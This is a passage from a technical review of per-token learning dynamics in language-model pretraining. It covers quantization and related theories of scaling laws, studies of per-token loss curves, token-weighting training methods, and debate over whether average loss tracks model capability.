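Lin and colleagues found that 11% of the tokens they sorted for Rho-1 kept a high loss throughout training, and they took these tokens to be mostly noise. Some may instead have been too hard for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. On the view that tokens are learned one after another, no fixed set of tokens matters most, because a model learns each token when it acquires the fact or skill needed to predict it.

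If tokens are learned one after another, in many abrupt steps, it isn't obvious why average loss falls along regular curves as models and training sets grow. These curves, called scaling laws, are roughly power laws, so each tenfold increase in size removes about the same fraction of the loss above the irreducible level.

### How separate steps can add up to a power law

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues assumed that predicting text requires many separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, such as the one for adding two numbers, and a model either has it or doesn't. They also assumed that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that how often each quantum is needed to predict text follows a power law.

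Let k be a skill's rank in order of frequency. The share of tokens that need skill k is then

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly frequency falls with rank, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each token needs exactly one skill, and that its loss is b without the skill and a with it. A model that has learned the first n skills has the average loss

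$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. The loss above the floor, a, therefore falls as a power of the number of skills.

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess falls as N^(−α). If a model needs m examples of a skill to learn it, then the last skill it learns from D training examples is the one for which D·p_n = m. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

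For example, suppose α is 1, the loss on a token falls from 5 nats to 1 when the model learns the skill, and learning each skill takes 100 examples.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Examples that need a skill not yet learned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 8.1% | 1.324 |
| 1 million | 77 | 0.78% | 1.031 |
| 100 million | 779 | 0.078% | 1.003 |

With each hundredfold increase in data, the model learns about ten times as many skills and its excess loss falls to about a tenth. After 10,000 training examples, nine tenths of the hard examples depend on skills 8 to 77. After 1 million, the model has learned all of those skills, and every hard example depends on a skill further down the list.

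The model learns skill 100 after about 1.6 million examples. On the examples that need it, the probability of the right token rises from 0.7% to 37%. The average loss over all examples falls by only 0.00024 nats, because about 6 in 100,000 examples need the skill.

The model also explains why repeating a text is of limited use, since a second pass supplies no new rare skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this to derive a joint law in which the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of distinct training text.

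Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task that fits its assumptions. Each input named one of 500 subtasks and supplied 100 random bits. The answer was whether the number of ones among three of those bits was odd or even, and each subtask used a different three. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In small neural networks, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell as a power law. The mechanism can therefore work, but its predictions were only roughly right even here. Rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory predicts, and the exponent for training steps was 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29.

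### Looking for the skills in a real model

For language, the same researchers recorded the loss of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The models had from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and back. Average loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, though the largest model did not fit the curve. An α this small would mean that ten times as many parameters remove only 17% of the excess loss, and that halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many. It would also mean that 30% of tokens need a skill ranked below the first million.

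Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. Tokens did not split into a learned group and an unlearned one, as they had in the artificial task. Some tokens' loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but more typically a token's loss improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind "monogenic", after traits that depend on one gene, and the second "polygenic", because several skills might each contribute. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process could be the simpler explanation. The abrupt drops might also be noise, since they had only one training run for each size.

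Michaud and colleagues then tried to identify the skills using the smallest model's gradients. The gradient of the loss on a token measures how much a small change in each parameter would change that loss. If a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, leaving out those it could have copied from earlier in the text. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into groups, in one case 400.

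Many groups made sense. One consisted of different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. Most groups contained a single repeated token, usually predictable for the same reason each time.

The quantitative test is how quickly group size falls with rank. If α is 0.083, the slope on logarithmic axes should be −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The predicted slope falls within the range from −1.04 to −1.44, but so do the slopes for every α from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the excess loss would take a model more than 30 million times larger for the lowest α in that range, and about five times larger for the highest. The method also gave a slope of −1.1 on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4. Because the researchers had to choose tokens that a very small model already predicted well, the groups provide no evidence about hard tokens.

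The quantization model does not accurately predict the pace of learning. With α at 0.083, it predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured 0.037 to 0.06 in the Pythia models. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) examines an alternative, the Domino model, in which skills are learned strictly one after another and the number learned grows in proportion to the number of steps. It predicts equal exponents for steps and model size, which fits the Pythia measurements slightly worse.

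### Following a million tokens through training

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Pingjie Wang, Peiru Yang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, looked for the steps directly. They did more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text, including Chinese and English, mathematics, books, papers and code.

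They considered three possible origins for the power law: it could come from the training procedure, such as its schedule; each token's own loss could fall as a power law; or different tokens could be learned at different points in training. In their examples, the loss on a token stayed on a high plateau, dropped within a limited stretch of training and settled on a lower plateau. The drop came at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. These results favour the third explanation.

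To measure the timing, Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to each token's loss:

$$\ell_i(s) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\big[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(s-\tau_i)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here s is the position along an axis, which can be training steps, amount of data or model size. The learning time τ_i is the point at which half of the drop has happened and the loss is falling fastest. Δ_i is the size of the drop and λ_i is its steepness, so the middle 80% of the drop spans about 4.4/λ_i. The fit also allowed rising curves, because models sometimes get worse on a token.

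The rate at which a token's loss falls is a bump centred on its learning time, which the study calls a learning pulse. If all tokens had the same pulse g and differed only in when it came, the average loss would fall at the rate

$$-\frac{dL}{ds} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(s-\tau)\,d\tau$$

where p(τ) is the distribution of learning times. The speed of progress at any moment would then depend on how many tokens were in the middle of their drop.

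The data fit this account well. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the average pulse looked much the same for tokens learned early and late, and the learning times approximately followed a power law. Replacing each token's pulse with the shared pulse barely changed the shape of the reconstructed curve. Across seven kinds of text, the average pulse shapes were almost identical, and the median drop in each was within 5% of the overall median of 0.815 nats.

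The same reconstruction also worked for data and model size. To vary the data, Wang and colleagues used 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens. To vary model size, they used 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. In four further tests with a much smaller model and different text mixtures and tokenizers, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in the rate at which loss fell.

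These figures are less conclusive than they look. The learning times come from the same loss curves that the reconstruction is meant to explain, so a good match mostly shows that the pieces are consistent. Fitting a sigmoid also assigns every token one main drop. A token that improves gradually still gets a learning time, with a wide pulse around it, and averaging pulses over many tokens hides the difference between gradual and sudden improvement. Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens improve at several model sizes. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because one main drop can stand out among smaller ones. But the study supports its claim about the timing of learning much better than the claim that each token is learned in a single step.

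The two groups also disagree about tokens that need several skills. In the account by Wang and colleagues, a token stays hard until the model has learned the last regularity it depends on:

$$\tau(x) \approx \max_{r \in R(x)} \tau(r)$$

where R(x) is the set of regularities needed for token x. The answer to a word problem would then remain unpredictable until the model had both the language and the arithmetic. In the polygenic account, each skill would lower the loss somewhat. The first rule gives one late drop and the second gives a staircase, so comparing the two fits token by token would help decide between them.

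A controlled experiment by Wang and colleagues provides more independent support. They trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, and only the final answer counted towards the loss. With equal numbers of each length, the model learned short expressions first and long ones last, and the average loss fell roughly in a straight line instead of as a power law. The shape of the average curve depends on the mixture of difficulties in the data, as the view predicts. The learning order is hard to explain with the original quantization model, in which frequency alone sets the order, because all lengths were equally frequent.

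### Tokens that a model never learns, or learns twice

If tokens are learned one after another, the order should be similar each time a model is trained. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained the same 124-million-parameter model five times, each time with different starting weights and the text in a different order. They tracked the loss on 1 million tokens that were not in the training data. A typical token's loss curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

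Even sudden rises and falls often came at the same point in all five runs. The texts came in random order, so the examples at that point can't explain the shared timing. Chang and colleagues infer that some learning becomes possible only once a model has reached a certain state. Early in training, the models' predictions first resembled those of a table of word frequencies, then those of a table of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. This fits the idea that tokens are learned one after another, but it also suggests that skills build on one another, whereas the quantization model treats them as independent.

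Chang and colleagues looked at 32 tokens with a very high final loss and very little fluctuation, and 78% of them never moved more than 20% from their starting loss. If tokens are learned one after another, the model may simply not have learned these yet, but they could also be noise, and we could tell only if a larger model learned them. In a version of the arithmetic experiment, Wang and colleagues gave random wrong answers to examples that the model had not learned by the end of an earlier run. This made almost no difference over the next 10,000 steps, which suggests that overly hard examples teach a model about as little as random answers do. A developer therefore has reason to avoid such examples for now whichever view is right, though the views differ on whether to return to them later.

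Other tokens are learned, lost and learned again. Among 269 tokens whose loss ended very low but had large increases along the way, 92% showed a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits (1.7 nats) that later reversed. Neither an on-off skill nor a single sigmoid can describe this pattern. Chang and colleagues point out that such a rise need not mean the model has become worse overall, since a better predictor can have a higher loss on a single token. For example, the model could replace a crude rule that was right by luck with a better rule that gets this token wrong, then recover when it learns the exception.

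These groups come from the extremes of the 1 million tokens, so their sizes don't show how common either pattern is. In Rho-1's classification, 12% of tokens ended with a clearly higher loss, though that was during continued training on mathematical text. A complete version of the view needs to include tokens that the model gets worse at predicting as well as those it gets better at.

An early drop in loss does not always mean that the model has learned the token, either. Chang and colleagues define a token's age of acquisition as the point where its loss has fallen halfway from chance to its lowest level. Among 122 tokens that were very unlikely given the preceding four tokens but had very early ages of acquisition, 96% never reached a loss more than 5% below chance. They still received an age of acquisition because every loss curve has a lowest point, even if it is barely below chance.

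### Power laws without separate skills

A power law in the average loss can arise without a list of skills. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives one from two measurable properties of text.

The first is how much context helps. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens. It falls towards a limit as

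$$H_n - H_\infty \sim n^{-\gamma}$$

The second is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. Its strength falls as n^(−β). In a training set of P tokens, random fluctuations have a size of about P^(−1/2), and a model can detect a connection only if it is stronger than these. Setting the two equal gives the longest useful context:

$$n^{-\beta} \sim P^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^*(P) \sim P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

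If the model quickly learns to use all the context within this range, its remaining excess loss comes from the context beyond it. Putting n* into the first formula gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \sim P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values of γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions broadly matched the loss curves of models trained on different amounts of these texts, without any parameter adjusted to fit. Cagnetta and colleagues could not feasibly count every context of length n, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models. The predictions are therefore not wholly independent of the models they describe.

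This theory also describes a sequence, but one in which longer and longer contexts become learnable. In TinyStories, doubling the useful context takes 3.4 times as much data. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models learn tokens later if predicting them requires more context. However, Cagnetta and colleagues could test contexts of only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those current models use, and they do not explain what a model learns at each distance.

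Other explanations don't need an ordered list. The quantization model assumes a power law in the data and derives power-law scaling from it. But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found power-law scaling in models trained on random walks over graphs, where the data had no explicit power-law structure. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes part of the loss to interference between features, which occurs because a network packs more features into its internal vectors than they have dimensions. This part of the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width. Another part shrinks because the network's layers average out one another's errors. Under these explanations, predictions for many tokens could all improve slightly together as a model grows.

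A model might also learn in both ways. Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes data that can consist either of separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, which a model learns like quanta, or of one dominant smooth structure, which it approximates more and more closely. These theories all predict a smooth average loss, but they can be told apart by the loss curves of individual tokens, which so far show both abrupt and gradual improvement.

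### Whether late tokens mark important skills

In the 300-billion-token experiment, Wang and colleagues compared average learning times across kinds of text. The model learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages first, then those in mathematics and factual knowledge, then those in explicit reasoning, question answering and code, with code last. This order might suggest, but does not show, that the tokens learned late are the ones that carry reasoning.

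But rare tokens were also learned late, as were tokens that depend on distant text. The researchers measured that dependence by finding the shortest context that recovered 90% of the model's full performance on a token. Learning time rose steadily with this length, up to contexts of more than 256 tokens. They report the three patterns separately, so it isn't clear how much of the delay for code or reasoning would remain among tokens with equal frequency and context dependence. Chinese tokens were also learned slightly later than English ones. The study suggests that tokenization and the balance of the corpus may be responsible, and the delay isn't evidence that Chinese text requires more reasoning.

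Chang and colleagues compared several properties together and found that a token's frequency and its probability given the previous four tokens were by far the best predictors of how early and stably models learned it. Models also tended to learn tokens later when the context was longer, but this effect was much smaller.

The theory also doesn't imply that tokens learned late are important. In the quantization model, late skills are the ones rarely needed to predict text, which can include recalling a minor official's name as well as using a technique for proving theorems. The arithmetic experiment shows that depth can delay learning even when frequency is equal. A token may therefore be learned late because it involves a difficult skill, a rare fact or an unfamiliar notation, and we can't tell which from its learning time alone.

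### Training on what a model is about to learn

Knowing when a model learns each token may help in choosing training data, even if it doesn't measure the token's importance. If the model learns hard tokens at a particular stage of training, the best examples should change as training proceeds.

Wang and colleagues tested this first on the arithmetic task. They recorded when a model learned each example, then restarted training from three earlier points, giving extra weight to examples from different parts of the range of learning times. Examples learned soon after the restart point helped most, while those learned much earlier or later had little effect. The most useful examples came from about a quarter of the way along the range when training resumed at step 100,000, and from 70% to 90% of the way along at step 300,000. Shifting 10 percentage points of the training mixture to the most useful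 examples let the model reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times faster, with the largest gain at the latest restart. Individual drops in loss came sooner but were no larger.

A model trained on a different mixture of lengths learned the examples in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.87 between their positions in the two runs. The order was less reliable for examples learned late. The comparison covered only the 5,955 of 10,000 test examples that both models learned within the period observed.

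The gains on real text were much smaller. The researchers estimated learning times for 1 billion tokens with a 290-million-parameter model and ranked passages by the share of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones, and validation loss fell 11% faster. In a second experiment, they extrapolated each passage's loss curve and kept shifting the mixture towards the passages with the largest predicted improvement. Over a run of 5 billion tokens, the model reached the same loss about 1.12 times faster, not counting the work of fitting the curves beforehand.

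Both experiments reweighted whole passages, because a model has to process the preceding text to predict any one token. Giving a passage more weight therefore also gave more weight to many tokens that the model had already learned or could not yet learn. This may partly explain the smaller gains, and it means the experiments do not isolate the effect of the tokens the model was ready to learn. Wang and colleagues measured the benefit only in validation loss and did not test whether the faster-learning models were better at mathematics, code or other tasks.

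## The case that average loss is enough

Wang and colleagues judged their training method only by how quickly average loss fell. On the third view, that test is enough, because a model's abilities follow from how well it predicts text overall. On this view, some tokens are harder than others and models learn them at different times, but ordinary training already handles those differences.

### Prediction, compression and OpenAI's series of losses

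Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made this case in November 2026, arguing that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. An ideal code uses −log₂ q bits for a token to which the model gave probability q, so the average loss in nats, divided by 0.693, is the length of the compressed text in bits per token. A million tokens take up about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 and about 137 kilobytes at 0.76. The better model can save that space only by using regularities that the other one missed, whether spelling conventions or the logic of a program. As in Branwen's argument, a model that has used up the easy regularities has to find harder ones to lower its loss further, but Branwen went on to ask which problems the last fractions of a bit came from.

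Pachocki's evidence is the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on held-out code from the company's codebase. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities he connects with each level of loss. One of these is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Average loss | Perplexity | Model | Abilities Pachocki connects with this level |
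|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Usable chain-of-thought reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Current models | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A newer model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
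| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | None yet | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he can't name |

Pachocki reports that soon after OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He prefers loss to benchmarks because models quickly reach the top of any benchmark, while loss has remained the same measure for years. Loss can also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. He therefore proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

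The series contains 13 models, but its evidence for a link between falling loss and new abilities comes mainly from two episodes, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and the steep fall that Cotra and Denain date from February 2026. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only about 0.01. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives losses of 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, 0.902 for o1's successor o3, and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and an unreleased model from November at 0.732. thezvi sees little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training.

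Pachocki also matched abilities to loss levels after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 does not specify any ability, so it would be hard to prove wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

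### The limits Pachocki concedes

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of loss as a measure, according to KIberblick. Each developer measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Anthropic's or Google's. Loss doesn't show what a model can do, and it is useful only to someone who already accepts that lower loss brings new abilities. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering the loss. Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

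That last weakness matters most for hard tokens. How much a given drop in loss matters depends on how far the loss still is above the irreducible level. If the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test code were 0.65, the step from 0.761 to 0.732 would have removed 26% of the remaining excess, but only 8% if it were 0.40. Near the irreducible level, most of the loss would come from tokens that no model can predict, so a large improvement on the few learnable ones left would barely change the average. Pachocki accepts that small improvements in loss would then be big leaps.

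The weakness about chain-of-thought reasoning is easier to fit into Raschka's argument. He says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply what it knows. Loss would then measure the knowledge available to the later stages. This is plausible, but it makes the view harder to test, because a rise in scores can be credited to pretraining if loss falls and to better access if loss stays the same.

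### Why ordinary training already favours hard tokens

Rho-1 and similar methods start from the idea that a model wastes effort when it trains on tokens it already knows. The ordinary loss limits that waste without any selection. A language model gives each token j in its vocabulary a score, called a logit and written z_j, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

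If the next token is y, the loss and its gradient, the rate at which it changes with each score, are

$$\ell = -z_y + \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = -(1-q_y), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = q_j \;\;\text{for } j \neq y$$

Gradient descent pushes the score of the right token up with strength 1 − q_y, where q_y is the probability the model gave that token, and pushes the other scores down by the same total amount. The strength is 0.01 for a token predicted at 0.99 and 0.99 for a token predicted at 0.01, so it takes 99 of the easy tokens to match one hard one.

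The invented text of 1,000 tokens used earlier, in which ten tokens were answers to mathematics problems, can serve as a small training batch.

| Tokens | Probability given to the right token | Push from each | Total push | Share of push | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 95% | 0.05 | 34 | 13% | 5% |
| 200 | 37% | 0.63 | 126 | 49% | 31% |
| 90 | 1.8% | 0.98 | 88 | 34% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 10 | 4% | 8% |

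Tokens of medium difficulty supply the largest share of the push. The 100 hardest tokens supply 38% of it, though they make up only 10% of the batch, and the easy tokens, which make up 70%, supply 13%. The hardest tokens have a smaller share of the push than of the loss because the push from one token can't exceed 1, while its loss has no upper limit.

However, noise produces just as strong a push. If the 90 tokens in the third row are random identifiers, about a third of the push comes from text with nothing to learn from, and only 4% comes from the ten mathematics answers. A selective method could in principle remove the identifiers and keep the answers.

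The harm from noise depends on whether its pushes cancel out. Averaged over many occurrences of a context, the gradient on the score of token j is q_j − p_j, the model's probability for that token minus its true frequency. Once the model's probabilities are right, the average gradient is zero. Suppose the next token is a random digit and the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1. Training pushes the score of the digit that appears up by 0.9 and the other nine down by 0.1 each. Over many random digits, each score gets one upward push of 0.9 for every nine downward pushes of 0.1, which cancel. In any single batch the pushes don't cancel exactly, so noise adds random error to the update from the learnable tokens. A model that trains on the same text many times can also memorise the digits. The small gain that Lin and colleagues got by dropping the hardest 30% of tokens is consistent with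 noise slowing learning more than misdirecting it.

The calculation covers only the scores, but training changes the parameters that produce them. A token's effect on a parameter is the sum, over all scores, of its push on each score times the rate at which that parameter changes the score. Hundreds of small pushes in the same direction can outweigh a few large ones that conflict, so tokens that supply 38% of the push may not account for 38% of the learning. Ordinary training therefore weights tokens unequally, but the formula doesn't guarantee that this weighting is the best one.

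### Equal loss and equal scores

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides strong experimental support for this view, though its models are now far behind the frontier. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text in a 4:1 ratio. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model and tested it on 12 sets of questions, which ranged from factual recall and reading comprehension to examinations and school mathematics.

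When Du and colleagues plotted scores against average loss, the points for all three model sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for longer did about as well as a large one with the same loss. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. They then trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and these largely followed the same curves. Meta's LLaMA models did too, except that the largest scored below the smaller ones at equal loss early in its training. Smoothing in the published LLaMA curves may explain the exception.

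Four of the tests behaved differently from the rest: MMLU and C-Eval, which have exam questions in English and Chinese, and GSM8K in both languages. Scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. On MMLU, where each question has four options, accuracy stayed at 25% until then. All-or-nothing marking can make gradual progress look sudden, so the researchers also measured the probability that the models gave to the right option on MMLU and C-Eval. This probability also began to rise only when the loss fell below a threshold.

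The threshold complicates the claim that average loss is enough. Average loss falls both before and after it reaches 2.2, so it does not by itself explain why examination scores start to rise there. Du and colleagues point to the difficulty of the tasks and suggest that a model may fit some patterns in its training text before it can fit others. They also caution that average loss differs from the loss on a task's answers, and that loss varies between documents. Their finding that examination questions become answerable at about the same average loss in every model fits the view that models learn tokens one after another.

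The models they trained themselves all shared one body of text, one tokenizer and nearly the same design. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, also from 2024, compared about 30 public models from different developers. It measured compression in bits per character to account for differences between tokenizers. As compression improved, the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics rose almost in a straight line.

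Since reasoning models appeared, equal loss no longer means equal scores. GPT-4o and o1 have the same base loss, but 机器之心 reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At almost the same loss, o3 scores 149. Du and colleagues tested models straight from pretraining, so their finding that equal loss means equal scores may still hold for base models, but it no longer applies to the systems people use. Kaplan shares this objection but still calls loss an excellent research tool.

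The idea of a threshold has held up better, since Pachocki's levels are thresholds of the same kind. His figures and the earlier 2.2 come from different texts and tokenizers, so they aren't on the same scale. The straight line that Huang and colleagues found now shifts over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open reasoning models with the same base perplexity, scores rise about half as fast as those of the best open models.

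### When equal averages hide different token profiles

In the invented text, learning to solve ten mathematics problems lowered the average loss by the same amount as predicting ordinary wording slightly better. Anyone who relies on average loss has to explain why such cases don't matter much in practice.

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. They followed Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, through training. At a given perplexity, loss was falling most on a similar subset of tokens in models of every size. Loss on the other tokens either stagnated or fell, rose and then fell again.

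If all models go through the same stages and the average loss falls steadily, each value of the average corresponds to exactly one stage, and so to a particular loss on each token. Two models with the same average then have the same loss on every token, even if a small minority of tokens accounts for all the progress at each stage. The result of Xia and colleagues thus supports both the use of average loss as a measure and the claim that the gains are concentrated.

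But the OPT models belong to one family, and changes in training can make a model depart from the pattern they share, as Rho-1's selective training and the small starting weights did. According to KIberblick, researchers at Google DeepMind showed in January 2026 that a model with lower perplexity isn't necessarily better.

Companies change their methods from one model to the next, and Raschka expects some future gains to come from decisions such as how much code to include in the training text. More code would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's test set, which is all code, without a matching improvement in other subjects. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 could reflect better prediction in general, a larger share of code in training, or both.

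There is some evidence that losses on different kinds of text move together. Ivanov got similar results for open models whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or miscellaneous pretraining data. But he compared whole collections of text, which all mix routine wording with steps that take reasoning. Two models could have the same perplexity on all three collections and still differ in which tokens they predict well.

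## What happens when training favours hard tokens or hard documents

Average loss can't show which tokens a model learned its abilities from, but training experiments can test whether hard tokens matter most. If they do, giving them more weight should improve the model, and dropping easy tokens should do little harm. The main objection is that favouring hard tokens also favours noise, such as misprints, random digits and arbitrary choices of wording.

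### Favouring hard tokens from the first step

*ESLM* ranks the tokens in each training batch by the current model's loss or entropy and trains on all but the easiest 10%. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124, 350 and 774 million parameters from scratch, on either about 9 billion tokens of web text or a 6-billion-token mixture of books, code, web pages and other sources. On the mixture, the models reached a given validation loss with 5.85% less computation than ordinary training. With equal computation, the smallest model averaged 39.1% on nine benchmarks when tokens were ranked by loss, compared with 38.4% for ordinary training. Nearly half of that gain came from COPA, a small test of cause and effect on which each score has a standard error of about 4.8 points.

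The saving in computation that *ESLM* reports is weak evidence that its models learned faster. By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. Skipping the gradient for a tenth of the tokens would save 0.4 of the six, or 6.7%. If *ESLM* counts its savings this way, its models needed about as many training steps as ordinary ones to reach the same loss. In that case, the result supports the prediction that dropping easy tokens does little harm, but not the prediction that models learn more when training concentrates on hard ones.

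The researchers also tried dropping between 5% and 50% of the tokens, and found the best balance at 10% to 20%. A version that adjusted the share of dropped tokens during training settled in the same range. So the evidence favours removing the easiest tokens over training on a small, hard minority.

In their comparison on this mixture, Rho-1 averaged 38.5%, almost the same as ordinary training. The reference model was an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same text rather than on curated text. This agrees with the control experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which most of the benefit disappeared without curated data.

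Su, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MiLe Loss*, kept every token but gave uncertain predictions more weight. They multiplied the ordinary loss by a factor that grows with the entropy H of the prediction:

$$\ell_t^{\text{weighted}} = (1+H_t)^{\gamma}\,\ell_t$$

Setting γ to 0 gives the ordinary loss, and the main experiments used γ = 1. Focal loss, an older alternative, multiplies each token's loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability of the correct token. Su and colleagues objected that focal loss treats "basketball" as hard after "I like playing", although its probability is low only because other sports fit equally well.

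Entropy weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A token with five equally likely continuations gets a focal factor of 0.8, which is 16 times the factor for a token predicted with 95% probability. Its entropy factor is 2.6, about twice the 1.2 for a token predicted with 95% probability and only one alternative. But a random digit, with ten equally likely values, still gets an entropy factor of 3.3.

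Su and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on the Pile, a public collection of English text from 22 sources. The scores below are averages over eight tests of common sense and language understanding.

| Model and training text | No examples in the prompt: ordinary loss | Entropy weighting | Five examples: ordinary loss | Entropy weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 468 million parameters, 100 billion tokens | 49.1 | 49.9 | 47.7 | 48.9 |
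| 1.2 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 51.7 | 52.5 | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 57.6 | 58.0 | 58.7 | 59.7 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 60.3 | 61.2 | 61.8 | 63.1 |

The gains are around one point and show no consistent trend with model size. Doubling the training text increased both gains shown for the largest model, but with one example in the prompt the gain fell from 0.7 to 0.3 points. One of the larger improvements was on TriviaQA, where the 6.7-billion-parameter model rose from 17.1 to 20.6 with no examples in the prompt. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25, it rose only from 29.4 to 29.7. Entropy weighting seems to have improved factual recall at least as much as reasoning.

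It also slightly raised average perplexity on the Pile, from 5.473 to 5.492, but lowered perplexity on the less frequent tokens that make up a fifth of the text. This is a small exception to the rule that lower average loss means better scores, and one of the few results that favour rare tokens specifically. With a much larger γ, benchmark scores fell too, which Su and colleagues attribute to neglect of the easy tokens.

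### Favouring tokens that depend on distant text

Like the LongCE method of Fang and colleagues, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, compared predictions made with more and less context. They extended the context of Llama-3 8B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training it further on about 2 billion tokens of old books. Each token's score was the absolute difference between its two losses:

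$$s_t = \big|\ln q_{\text{short}}(x_t) - \ln q_{\text{long}}(x_t)\big|$$

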